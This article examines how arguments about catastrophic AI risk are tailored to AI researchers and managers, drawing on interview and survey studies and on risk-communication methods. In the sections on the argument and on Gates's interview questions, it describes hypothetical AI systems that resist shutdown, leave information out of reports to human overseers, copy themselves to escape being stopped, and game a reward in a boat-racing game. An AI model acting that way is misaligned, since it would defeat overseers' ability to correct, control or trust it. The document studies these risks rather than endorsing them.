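# Tailoring AI risk arguments to the beliefs and vocabulary of researchers and managers

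## The risk argument, its audiences and the disputed words

Since the early 2000s, a loose community of philosophers, computer scientists and campaigners has argued that advanced AI could do severe and perhaps irreversible harm, up to human extinction. The people best placed to lower that risk are often the ones building the technology, so advocates have aimed much of their persuasion at AI researchers and their managers. Tailoring the argument means starting from what these listeners already believe and dropping words that sound to them like science fiction or marketing. Critics object that removing the alarming words may change the claim.

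### The argument in four steps

Advocates differ on details, but the core of the case runs like this:

1. Developers will build AI systems that match or exceed human ability in most intellectual work. (A forecast.)
2. Some of those systems will pursue goals that their makers did not intend. (A technical claim.)
3. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without interference, so these systems will tend to gather resources and to resist correction. (A technical claim.)
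4. Humans may then lose control and fail to win it back. (A forecast.)

Whether and when very capable AI systems arrive depends on money, chips and the pace of research. A listener can believe that such systems will never arrive, or that they are forty years away, without disputing any claim about how they would behave.

AI systems can acquire unintended goals because developers train them rather than writing goals into them line by line. Training rewards outputs that score well on some measure, which is only a stand-in for what the developers want. AI Impacts' *Glossary of AI Risk Terminology and common AI terms* calls the extreme case "perverse instantiation", as when a system given the goal of making people smile paralyses their face muscles in the smiling position. A common objection is that a clever enough system would know what people meant. Advocates of the risk argument answer with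 the orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. On that view, a system could understand the intention perfectly and still not have the goal of serving it.

The claim about resources and correction is called instrumental convergence. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, described such "basic AI drives" in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later gave the thesis its present name. It holds that certain subgoals are useful for a wide range of final goals and situations. Staying switched on, for example, helps with nearly every task, as does having money or computing power. The term sounds like economics, and it obscures a distinction critics stress, between a subgoal being useful and a system actually pursuing it. AI Impacts also lists "tool AI", software that is more flexible and capable than today's but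 not goal-directed. A researcher who expects AI to remain a tool in this sense can accept the whole thesis but deny that it applies to such systems.

Whether humans would lose control depends partly on institutions. It also depends heavily on how fast a superintelligence emerges, because people who have decades can notice problems and fix them. The glossary calls this emergence a "takeoff", which is slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. Other factors are whether one system pulls far ahead or many compete, and whether a company would switch off a product that earns money.

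The steps form a chain, so a listener's overall probability is the product of four probabilities, each conditional on the steps before it. Suppose two invented listeners each give 90% to three of the steps and 10% to the fourth, so both end at about 7%. The first doubts that training produces unintended goals, and the second doubts that very capable systems will arrive. Both then see strong evidence that training produces unintended goals. If the first listener moves from 10% to 50% on that step, her total rises to about 36%. The second already gave that step 90%, so even certainty would raise his total only to about 8%. An advocate who knows only that both are "sceptics" can't tell which evidence to show each of them.

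### Five terms and what they carry

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds humans across most tasks, though published definitions differ widely. AI Impacts defines it as skill at a range of intellectual work at least as varied as one human's. This definition specifies breadth but not cost, speed or whether the system acts on its own. Mark Gubrud used the phrase in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security. In the early 2000s, Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg adopted it to distinguish a research ambition from "narrow" systems built for one job. The term still suggests that ambition, which some researchers see as a goal and others as a sales pitch.

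Nick Bostrom defined *superintelligence* as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the word common, though the mathematician I. J. Good had written of an "ultraintelligent machine" in 1965. Bostrom allowed for a system that does what a human intellect does but much faster, or a large number of smaller intellects whose joint performance far exceeds that of anything that exists. Many people take the word to mean a single godlike mind, and a listener who scoffs at that may find it easy to picture a data centre full of fast, competent copies. Since September 2026 the US government has also used the word as a label for AI in general.

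The term *existential risk* comes from a 2002 paper by Nick Bostrom. It covers outcomes that would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In conversation, people tend to drop the second part and use the term as an apocalyptic-sounding synonym for extinction. The definition also excludes a disaster that killed a million people but left civilisation able to recover, though any manager would want to prevent such a disaster.

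*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. The term spread in the mid-2010s through the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who spoke of "value alignment", and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in California. It suggests engineering more than catastrophe. AI Impacts describes closely related problems under other names. The "first principal-agent problem", which should be familiar to anyone who has run a team, is getting an employee to fulfil a sponsor's wishes, and the "second" is getting an AI to fulfil a developer's.

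These five terms, including instrumental convergence, are a small sample of the vocabulary. The Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in advanced AI governance* reviews 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI alone. It also cites a finding by Krafft and colleagues that definitions of AI stressing "technical functionality" are more common among AI researchers, while those stressing "human-like performance" are more common among policymakers. The term AGI stresses human-like performance, so an advocate who opens with it may be using language that researchers favour less. The finding is only suggestive here, because it concerns definitions of AI in general and covers policymakers rather than company managers.

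The Institute for Law & AI doubts that any single definition is best, and asks whether a definition is meant for building the technology, studying its effects or regulating it. A bad choice can cause problems once a rule depends on it. In the 1990s, US export controls defined a "high-performance computer" by a threshold that started at 195 million theoretical operations per second. Chips improved so fast that officials had to change the figure six times within a decade, and the controls still became less and less effective. In conversation, an advocate can use an easier remedy and taboo the disputed word, which means both sides agree not to use it and say instead what they meant by it.

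### What researchers and managers decide

Researchers decide what to work on for the next few years and what to suggest to doctoral students. As peer reviewers, they also decide which papers a journal or conference accepts. If reviewers regard loss of control as speculation, work on it is hard to publish and young scientists avoid it. Managers control budgets, deadlines and the conditions for releasing a product, including how many people test a model before launch, how long the testing lasts and what result would hold back the launch.

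The same step of the argument therefore has to lead to something different for each audience. For a researcher, the claim about unintended goals becomes useful as a question to work on, namely how to tell that a model has learned the stand-in measure instead of the goal behind it. For a manager, it has to lead to a condition someone could check before a given date. A manager might accept all four steps and still change nothing, because none of them concerns this release or because a rival would ship anyway, and more evidence about training will not help in either case. Senior scientists in companies often run teams and budgets too, so an advocate has to find out which decision the person faces.

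### The mental models approach

Specialists in other fields faced this difficulty long before AI researchers did. Scholars at Carnegie Mellon University developed the mental models approach to risk communication around the early 1990s, and Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues turned it into a handbook, *Risk Communication* (2002). A mental model here is the set of beliefs a person uses to interpret new information about a hazard. The handbook's second chapter, *Our Mental Models Approach*, criticizes communicators for typically asking technical experts what people should hear, then sending the draft to staff or expert committees for approval. Nobody consults the audience, and when the message fails, the communicators may conclude that the audience was stupid or hysterical. The handbook's five-step procedure is a fair standard for judging attempts to persuade researchers and managers about AI.

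Radon, a radioactive gas that seeps from the ground into houses, shows how it works. Experts at the US Environmental Protection Agency ranked indoor radon near the top of 31 environmental problems in 1987, as Ann Bostrom, in *Risk Perceptions* (1997), recounts. Polls of the public from about the same time put it much lower, well below chemical waste. (Ann Bostrom, a co-author of the handbook, is not the Nick Bostrom of *Superintelligence*.)

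**Communicators map what experts know.** They begin with the decision the audience faces, which for radon is whether to test the house and what to do about a high reading. They then gather the relevant science, usually in an influence diagram, where nodes represent factors and an arrow runs from one factor to another if knowing the first should change the prediction of the second. The map is less neutral than it looks. Ann Bostrom points out that experts who focus on the worst possible outcome can reach different conclusions from experts who average over all outcomes, even when they agree on every probability. This problem is greater for AI because experts also disagree about the probabilities, and an accurate map would have to show those disagreements.

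*Assessing what to address in science communication* (Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom, 2013) advises starting audience interviews with a question that suggests no ideas or terminology. Their climate interviews of the early 1990s opened with "tell us about climate change". People brought up the ozone hole and spray cans and rarely mentioned energy use, a confusion that a more specific question might have concealed. The interviewer asks what people understand by the experts' terms only later, and must not correct anyone. Domain experts find this especially hard, perhaps because they care so much about the subject. Ten to fifteen interviews often capture the most common beliefs. *Mental Models for Scientists Communicating With the Public* (Kara Morgan and Baruch Fischhoff, 2023) reports that the radon interviews revealed a belief few experts would have guessed. People thought radon was a long-lasting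 contaminant, like the waste at a toxic dump, when householders can readily fix the problem.

**A survey shows how common each belief is.** A dozen interviews reveal which beliefs exist but cannot show how many people hold them, so investigators then send a questionnaire to a larger sample. Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom warn against skipping the interviews, since the questionnaire may then miss beliefs that matter or use words that respondents misread, but investigators may be tempted to skip them when respondents are busy. *How Dutch orthopedic healthcare professionals perceive antibiotic resistance* followed the approach with hospital staff but replaced the interviews with open-ended questionnaires because the staff had so little time. That is a reasonable way to save time, though it prevents investigators from asking follow-up questions. Together, the interviews and the survey give the communicator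 an audience model, which is an explicit account of what listeners believe, what they value and what they understand by the key words.

**The communicator drafts a message to fill the gaps** found by comparing the audience's beliefs with the experts' map. In *Development and Evaluation of Communications*, a later chapter of the handbook, Morgan and colleagues note that interviews and questionnaires typically uncover far more gaps and misconceptions than a message of modest length can address, so the communicator has to pick the ones that affect the decision. Someone who thinks radon contaminates a house permanently has little reason to test for it, so the message needs to explain that the problem can be fixed rather than teach nuclear physics. The experts' map may also need correcting. Kara Morgan and Fischhoff describe food-safety experts in Kenya who had not known that consumers rejected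 disinfected poultry for fear of the chemicals, and they advise adding such factors to the map. This matters more with AI researchers than with householders, since the researchers may know more than the advocate about the technical steps.

The simplest way to test a draft is to have members of its audience read it and say aloud whatever comes to mind. In *Evaluating Risk Communications* (1994), Ann Bostrom and colleagues compared three radon brochures using this method, problem-solving tasks, and a true-false test that let readers express uncertainty about their answers. Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom add a randomised trial, in which researchers give the message to only some participants and compare the two groups' understanding, decisions and behaviour.

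What counts as passing depends on the purpose, and the sources differ slightly on what that is. Kara Morgan and Fischhoff write that risk communication seeks "to inform decisions, not manipulate them", while Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom accept changing behaviour as a legitimate goal alongside informing people. The difference is small for a radon leaflet, because most householders who understand the hazard will want to deal with it. It matters more for the AI argument, because a researcher who has understood all four steps may still reject one of them for good reasons. An advocate who counts only converts would record that conversation as a failure, even though it succeeded in informing the researcher.

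## What AI researchers said in 97 interviews and a survey of 111 experts

Two projects took the first steps of this procedure with AI researchers, though neither followed it exactly. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford University, interviewed 97 researchers about the future of AI and tried the main arguments for severe risk on them. Severin Field, a research fellow in Cambridge, later turned objections from some of those interviews into a questionnaire, which 111 experts answered. Field (2025) concluded in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* that scepticism may come more from not knowing the literature than from rejecting its premises. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) If Field is right, advocates mainly need to explain the argument, but some sceptics may understand it and reject one of its steps,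 and more explanation will do little to persuade them.

### How Gates ran the interviews

Gates picked 92 of the interviewees at random from researchers who had submitted papers in 2021 to NeurIPS or ICML, two of the largest machine learning conferences, according to *Interviews*, the project's web page. The other five came through recommendations. Gates later explained that the invitation asked about the benefits and risks of AI but did not mention AI safety, to avoid attracting people who already cared about it. Usually fewer than 5% replied. Gates paid those who took part, and thinks the sample leans towards friendly, sociable people who had time to spare or wanted the money. Most were young academics. Of the 97 interviewees, 38 were doctoral students and 57 worked in the United States, and the estimated median age was 30.

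Each conversation lasted 40 to 60 minutes on Zoom. The early ones opened with easy questions about the interviewee's own work, which Gates (2022) called "my softball section" in *Interview with David Duvenaud*. Gates then asked what excited and worried people most about AI, and what the world would look like in 50 years or more. Three core questions followed, on advanced AI, alignment and instrumental incentives. Questions about policy and working on alignment came late, if time allowed. Putting the open questions first, as Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom recommend, let people name their own worries before they heard Gates's. They mentioned bias, surveillance, manipulation, military uses and another "AI winter", a long stall in the field. Most had never thought about AI 50 years ahead.

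Gates introduced each core question with a short story:

- **Advanced AI.** Gates described "very general capable systems" that might replace all current human jobs, so that there could be an AI chief executive or an AI scientist. Ten years of deep learning had led to GPT-3, a language model that could write, translate, and do some coding and maths. More money, talent and hardware might carry this all the way to general systems, or researchers might hit a limit and need a new approach. Would it ever happen, and if so when?
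- **Alignment.** Someone tells the AI chief executive to maximise profit without exploiting people, running out of money or causing side effects. Programmers find it hard to put such wishes into mathematical form. Gates then asked about the claim that highly intelligent systems "will fail to optimize exactly what their designers intended", and that this is dangerous.
- **Instrumental incentives**, Gates's name for instrumental convergence. The AI chief executive notices that some of its plans fail because people shut it down. It needs human approval, and the humans want a one-page memo, so it leaves some information out. Nobody has given it a survival instinct. Gates asked whether such systems would have an incentive to avoid shutdown, and whether that is dangerous.

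The chief executive was a good example because it gives the system a goal, a boss and a reason to hide things, all familiar to listeners from ordinary companies. It also doesn't require a robot or a superintelligence. But it may have prompted one of the most common replies, that humans have alignment problems too.

Gates responded to many objections with counterarguments. When interviewees said that people could physically stop a dangerous system, Gates often answered that a system with human-level reasoning might foresee this and copy itself to the internet. Some thought machines would never match human creativity, and Gates pointed out that evolution had produced creative humans without understanding anything. Gates also steered a number of interviewees away from discussing consciousness, because the danger doesn't depend on it. These responses broke the rule in mental models interviewing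 against correcting interviewees. Gates wanted to explore arguments, which is a reasonable aim, but answers from late in an interview therefore partly reflect how well a sympathetic interviewer argued.

### What the interviewees believed

Gates and a colleague quantified the transcripts by tagging the answers with short labels. The colleague did most of the tagging, and Gates did not systematically check the tags. Neither worked blind. One person could receive contradictory tags, because people changed their minds or hedged. For the main comparisons, anyone who called an argument valid at any point counted as accepting it, which makes the researchers look more persuaded than they were.

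Of the 97 researchers interviewed, 73 (75%) said at some point that humanity would eventually build advanced AI. Of these, 32% gave a date within 50 years, 40% said 50 to 200 years, 18% said more than 200 years, and 28% gave a very wide range. (The shares add up to more than 100% because some gave more than one answer.) Another 22% of those interviewed thought it would never happen, most often because they could not see how current progress would lead to it. In all, thirty people said "never" at some point, but nine of them also gave a date. In the four of these nine transcripts that were checked, the date came later in the conversation, which suggests that at least some people revised their view while they talked.

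The alignment argument persuaded 55 of the 95 people who responded to it (58%), and the instrumental incentives argument persuaded 55 of 91 (60%). But 58 people called the alignment argument invalid at some point, so at least 18 people both rejected it and were persuaded by it at different points. After 86 interviews, Gates's impression was that researchers were "much less agreeable" about instrumental incentives than about alignment, but the final counts don't show this difference. Perhaps people resisted the instrumental incentives argument more before conceding, which the tags could not record, or perhaps Gates remembered a few stubborn conversations. Either way, a difference of a few percentage points in these data means very little.

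The objections are more useful than the totals, because they show which step of the four-step argument people rejected. Against alignment, researchers commonly said that:

- the ordinary progress of the field would solve the problem;
- humans have alignment problems too, so the danger has a familiar ceiling;
- developers would test systems before release and catch the failures;
- nobody would design the objective in a way that caused the trouble;
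- alignment does not have to be perfect.

Most people who objected to the instrumental incentives argument said that developers would not design the objective that way, or that people or other AI systems would monitor the system. Both objections were tagged "invalid", but they apply to different steps of the argument. Someone who thinks designers will specify better objectives doubts that AI systems will acquire unintended goals at all, so an advocate would need to show them how training goes wrong. Someone who relies on testing and oversight may accept that AI systems could have bad goals and an incentive to resist, but expects humans to stay in control. The advocate would need to show this person why oversight might fail.

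Seventeen other interviewees considered misuse of AI a bigger problem, and 11 thought other large-scale risks were more dangerous, perhaps partly because Russia invaded Ukraine during the weeks of the interviews. Gates had some sympathy for another reply, that nobody can usefully predict how systems several breakthroughs away will fail.

Interviewees who expected advanced AI were more likely to accept both technical arguments, with correlations of about 0.27 and 0.28, even though whether AGI will arrive is logically separate from how it would behave. Some interviewees had just dismissed the possibility of such a machine, so they probably found it hard to take later questions about its motives seriously. An advocate could first explain the technical claims using today's systems. Gates's talk about the project used a boat-racing game in which designers rewarded a program for points, and it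 circled one corner of the course collecting bonuses instead of finishing the race.

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, seem to need less convincing. Only 30% of them never accepted the alignment argument, compared with 57% of computer vision researchers. Each figure is based on about 20 people, and the team compared many subgroups, so some gaps of this size would appear by chance.

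### What the interviews changed

At the end of July 2022, five to six months after the interviews, Gates emailed 86 of the participants and 82 replied. This high response rate suggests that few people resented the interview. Forty-two of the 82 (51%) said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it had caused them to do something new in their work.

The question did not ask in which direction beliefs had moved, so the 51% is not necessarily the share of researchers who were persuaded. Among those who had accepted the alignment argument during the interview, 45% reported a lasting effect, compared with about 60% of the rest. Some of the rest may have accepted the argument later, while others may have strengthened their objections or simply remembered the interview as interesting. Yes-or-no answers by email do not distinguish between these cases. The study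 also had no comparison group, and the striking new models that appeared in April and May 2022 could have shifted beliefs independently of the interviews.

The reported actions are just as hard to interpret. Gates asked 55 people, mostly those who had seemed receptive, whether they would work on alignment, and 13 were potentially interested. Nearly all of the 13 said they would have to learn more first, or would need a specific research problem or some incentive. Eleven of them answered the follow-up, and none reported doing anything new. The 12 people who reported new actions had either said no to alignment research or never answered the question, and almost none had heard of alignment before the interview. These numbers are tiny, but they are a reason not to treat polite interest as a result.

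The interviews also predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. The most common reason interviewees gave for thinking AGI would never come was that current progress was not leading to it, but they were judging the AI of early 2022. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) points out that by 2026 AI systems could perform well enough to win the International Mathematical Olympiad, more than a decade earlier than forecasters had predicted. The 2022 timelines are therefore not reliable evidence of what researchers think now. The objections about design, testing and oversight do not depend on how far off AGI is, so they are probably less outdated.

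### Field's questionnaire

Field used the language model Claude to extract the main objections from 42 of Gates's interviews, then reworded the top nine as statements that people could agree or disagree with on a five-point scale. The mental models approach prescribes this order, with interviews first and a survey second. Field emailed 1,090 people, and about 10% responded. Most of those invited had published at NeurIPS, about 100 were doctoral students, and about 20 were Field's LinkedIn contacts. Most of the safety researchers who responded had taken part in the Cambridge ERA:AI fellowship, which also funded the study.

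Field defined AGI as AI that is "better at STEM research than the best human scientists", possibly with other advanced abilities. Gates had described AGI in terms of replacing all human jobs, so the two projects' answers about it are not directly comparable.

The statements most relevant to the risk argument are below. The last three columns give average agreement, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), before participants read anything.

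| Statement | All who agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
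| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The last statement supplied the paper's best-known figure, which is 78% in the abstract and 77% in the results. The figure is easy to overread because the statement gives no probability, does not mention AGI or extinction, and leaves each reader to decide what counts as catastrophic. In free-text answers, one respondent named unethical corporations as the most pressing risk, and another named slow structural harms such as inequality and fake news. Since 43% also thought that people overstate catastrophic risks, at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, since someone can think a risk deserves concern and still think that people overstate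 it.

More surprisingly, academics and industry researchers expect AI systems to have self-preservation drives almost as much as safety researchers do, but they are far more confident that people could switch the systems off. Gates's interviewees had also often relied on human oversight. If this pattern is real, an advocate who spends half an hour arguing that AI systems will resist shutdown may be defending a point the listener half accepts, when they disagree about whether the systems could succeed.

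Field sees two worldviews in the answers. People with the "AI as a controllable tool" view tend to say that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that we can turn them off and that the risks are overstated. They want AGI sooner and know less of the safety vocabulary. People with the "AI as an uncontrollable agent" view expect AIs to have drives for self-preservation and control, want researchers to worry about catastrophe, and know the vocabulary better. These worldviews are clusters of statements whose answers correlate, not groups of respondents. The diagram of the clusters includes correlations as weak as 0.25, which means that the answer to one statement may account for only about 6% of the variation in answers to another. Averages near the middle of the scale also suggest that many people have mixed views. An advocate who hears a researcher say AI is "just a tool" should therefore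 still ask whether the researcher thinks we could turn it off.

To see whether arguments shifted these beliefs, Field randomly assigned each participant one of four readings:

- an excerpt by Stuart Russell summarising the alignment problem;
- Bill Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, which deals mainly with other technologies;
- part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a vivid scenario of the near future;
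- as a baseline, a WIRED article about AI misuse that mentions neither AGI nor existential risk.

Participants then rated the same statements again. Concern rose slightly, but not enough for Field to rule out chance, and no reading clearly raised it more than the others. Readers rated Russell's excerpt the most plausible. Respondents' written complaints included naive extrapolation from trend lines and "the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Only 87 people reached the final third of the survey, about 22 per reading, so the experiment could have detected only a large difference. It does not show that all arguments work equally badly. Gates and Burns separately tested a wider choice of readings.

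### Does unfamiliarity cause scepticism?

Field asked how well people knew four terms from AI safety. Only 21% knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. (The abstract gives 21% as the share who "had heard of" it, which is too low.) For scalable oversight (ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors), the figures were 23% and 58%. The alignment problem was better known, at 47% and 33%. People who knew these terms tended to worry more. Of those who knew scalable oversight, 15% thought we could always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others. People more familiar with instrumental convergence also tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated (a correlation of −0.23).

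This relationship is weak, although Field calls it strong in the conclusion. The correlation is −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in that answer. It could still reflect a real cause, but it could also have another explanation.

The safety researchers could almost by themselves produce the correlation Field found between familiarity with instrumental convergence and disagreement that AI risks are overstated. The shares for each profession fit a total of 86 people, which would include about eight safety researchers, while the averages in the table fit a group of seven. Suppose these seven knew the term well, and that familiarity with it was unrelated to concern among everyone else. Because the seven disagreed so strongly with the claim that risks are overstated, the whole sample would still show a correlation of roughly −0.2, depending on how the familiarity scores were spread.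 Field's result is therefore close to what one would see if familiarity made no difference to ordinary machine learning researchers.

The gap over the off switch holds up somewhat better under this test. Between 20 and 26 respondents knew scalable oversight, depending on how many answered, so the 15% who trusted the off switch were three or four people. The safety researchers averaged 1.29, so none of them can have been in that group. If all seven knew the term and we leave them out, the share rises from 15% to a little over 20%, still well below 41%. But that share is based on fewer than 20 people, so a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. Anyone with the raw data could settle this by recalculating the correlations without the safety researchers.

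Concern may also come before familiarity. People who find a danger plausible read about it and pick up the vocabulary, while someone who thinks AGI is 200 years away has little reason to learn about coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if we were wiser and better informed. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* used a larger dataset, AI Impacts' 2022 survey, and found that researchers who had thought more about very advanced AI were more worried about existential risk and keener on safety research. But a survey that questions people once can't show whether thinking about advanced AI made them worry or the other way around.

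People can know an idea without knowing the term for it, so a vocabulary test is a poor measure of whether someone has considered the argument. In Field's survey, 63% hardly knew the term "instrumental convergence", yet 51% expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is much of what the term means. Respondents could have got the idea from films, colleagues or their own reasoning. Experts also don't know every specialised term in their own field, and 41% of respondents were just as unfamiliar with Markov random fields, a standard topic in machine learning.

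Researchers' responses after somebody explained the argument to them are better evidence, but they were mixed. In Gates's interviews, 41% of the researchers had heard of AI alignment beforehand. About 63% of these accepted the alignment argument, compared with about 53% of those who had never heard of it. That difference is small, and many who knew of the subject rejected the argument. Unfamiliarity clearly isn't a barrier for everybody, since 30 people who had never heard of alignment accepted the argument within minutes. But 40 of the 95 never accepted it, even after Gates had explained it and answered their objections.

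Field's reading experiment supports the same conclusion. If ignorance kept people sceptical, a clear introduction should have changed their views, but it hardly did. Field interprets the small shifts as a sign of robust worldviews and perhaps defensiveness. That is possible, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that sceptics mainly lack information. The explanation most favourable to Field's hypothesis is that five minutes with an excerpt cannot make up for years of missing background.

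In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a short talk at Harvard on the case that AI could cause human extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then raised counterarguments with him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. Eighty-nine people answered the same survey before and after. Their average estimate of the probability of extinction or a similar catastrophe rose from about 51% to 57%. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates, and none raised them.

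This supports Field's hypothesis in one way, because the newcomers' estimates changed most. It also counts against the hypothesis, because familiarity had no significant correlation with people's estimates before the talk, so the less informed were not more sceptical to begin with. But the audience had chosen to attend a talk based on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and only eight of the 89 were faculty or academic researchers. Nobody took the survey twice without hearing the talk, so some of the change may come from wanting to please the speaker, who was also a co-author.

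Unfamiliarity probably keeps some researchers from worrying, mainly those who have never thought about the question. But there is little evidence that it explains scepticism among people who build AI in general, because too many people in the 97 interviews raised objections just after hearing the case. A proper test would teach the concepts to a random half of a group of sceptical researchers and ask both halves about their views months later.

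### What researchers said later

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) complicates Field's first study. It reports interviews with 25 researchers, held in August and September 2025, about AI that does AI research and might then improve itself faster and faster. Eleven of the researchers worked or had worked at frontier AI companies, and nine were academics. Twenty of the 25 placed this among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the premise, and only two disliked the term "intelligence explosion".

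The figure of 20 out of 25 can't be generalized to all researchers, because the team invited 182 people, found many of them through papers and workshops on self-improving AI, and recruited ten through personal contacts and recommendations. The participants' explanations are more useful than the count. Researchers at the companies said they discussed these scenarios regularly and their leaders encouraged it. One academic said that raising them at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and a researcher at a company thought academics feared for their funding. Participants also pointed out that strong believers leave universities for the companies, and that companies answerable to investors have reason to exaggerate what their systems can do.

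Some of this is unfamiliarity, since several academics admitted that they had hardly considered the question. But part of the reason they hadn't is that their colleagues would laugh at them, which a reading list will not change. An advocate might do better to bring a respected academic who already works on the problem, or a peer-reviewed paper, so that the listener risks less ridicule by taking the subject seriously.

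Larger surveys suggest that worry has grown since Gates's interviews. AI Impacts' *FAQ* lists four rounds of its survey of AI researchers, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026, in Hungarian) reports that the last round was published in September 2026. In that round, the median researcher gave a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5% in 2023. The median forecast gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042. In the 2022 interviews, most of those who expected advanced AI did not predict it within 50 years. The interviews and surveys asked different questions, and forecasts depend on the definition used, but these differences probably don't explain all of such a large change.

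These figures also have limits. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, about 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after it removed people invited by mistake. The answers date from December 2024, so they were more than 18 months old on publication. They also don't show that advocates' arguments worked, because the almost three years of rapid progress between the interviews and this survey may have persuaded researchers instead.

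Two other studies asked different questions, and both found considerable concern. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a Delphi study from late 2025, in which 272 experts gave ratings over several rounds. They gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if business continued as usual. "Catastrophic" could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses, a much lower bar than extinction. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. A manager can consider a $100 billion loss without holding any view on superintelligence, and a researcher might want a slower pace for reasons that have little to do with extinction.

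These surveys may be least informative about researchers at frontier AI companies, the people advocates most want to reach. AI Impacts draws its sample from authors at leading conferences and one journal, and frontier companies now publish less there, so their researchers are probably underrepresented. Field's first survey included only about 14 people from industry of any kind. The best evidence here about researchers at the leading companies is a handful of interviews in which they described AI risk as an everyday topic of conversation at work. An introduction written for academics in 2022 will probably explain things these researchers already discuss.

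## Which pitches and readings academics accepted

In 2022 two projects looked for ways to present the risk argument that researchers would accept. Marius Hobbhahn, then a doctoral student in Tübingen, Germany, adjusted his pitch over several years of conversations with other academics. Vael Gates, who had run the 97 interviews, and Collin Burns collected ratings of eight introductory texts from about 28 machine learning researchers. In both projects, researchers preferred technical introductions to warnings about extinction. But the highest-rated text contained little argument for severe risk, so the raters may have accepted only a milder claim.

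### Hobbhahn's conversations

In *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety*, Hobbhahn (2022) counted between 100 and 200 conversations, depending on what qualifies as one. Some were long discussions with one person, and others were invited talks, group meetings or short exchanges in front of a poster. Most of his listeners were PhD students, but they ranged from undergraduates to senior professors. He and Nikos Bosse took the poster, headed "AI safety introduction - questions welcome", to two European doctoral events with roughly 150 and 200 students. Hobbhahn was at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation in London, when Prospect magazine interviewed him and called him one of the field's leaders.

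People were less likely to take him seriously when he opened with existential risk. He thinks they suspected him of wanting attention or of "Pascal's mugging", which means pressing someone to act on a tiny chance of an enormous loss. He is similarly sceptical of other people's warnings, such as a claim that overuse of fertiliser will end civilisation, mostly because he can't think of the steps that would lead there.

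So he began to explain the mechanism first. He opened with a technical problem such as uncontrollability (operators being unable to correct or stop a system) or interpretability (working out what a neural network is doing inside), and he generally left extinction until somebody asked. *Marius’ alignment pitch*, his write-up of what he usually told academics, has five claims:

1. **Scaling tends to work.** Bigger models with more data and computing power have performed better, and nothing suggests that human intelligence is a limit. Most people accepted this with some caveats.
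2. **Powerful deep learning systems could become uncontrollable.** A system that maximises a goal has an incentive to preserve that goal and to remove human control, and it might deceive people.
3. **Interpretability is low.** Nobody understands how large neural networks reach their decisions. Here he told the story of the boat-racing program that collected bonuses instead of finishing. People who worked on neural networks "just keep nodding".
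4. **Any powerful tool calls for caution.** Even driving a car requires a licence.
5. **Current incentives are dangerous.** Academics have to publish, companies and countries want to reach AGI first, and one careless developer could be enough to cause a disaster.

The second claim is the hardest to explain, and Hobbhahn put it second only because that suited the poster's layout. It restates the idea of instrumental convergence. He preferred the term "uncontrollability" because it is "less weird than alignment", a word that leads listeners to ask whose values the AI should follow. That is a real question, but it distracts from whether anyone could correct the system.

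The change of vocabulary therefore left most of the four-step argument in place, but the five claims don't explicitly state the last step, that humans might permanently lose control. A listener could agree with all five and conclude only that AI companies should be more careful. When a reader of Hobbhahn's post asked whether the poster's mention of "catastrophic outcomes" from "more-powerful-than-human" AI was already alarmist, he replied that many conversations reached existential risk, but usually after about 30 minutes. He added that a speaker who admits how uncertain experts are is more persuasive than one who announces that everyone is going to die. Another reader worried that people would keep misunderstanding the field if advocates avoided its main concern. Hobbhahn answered that he only advised against *starting* with it.

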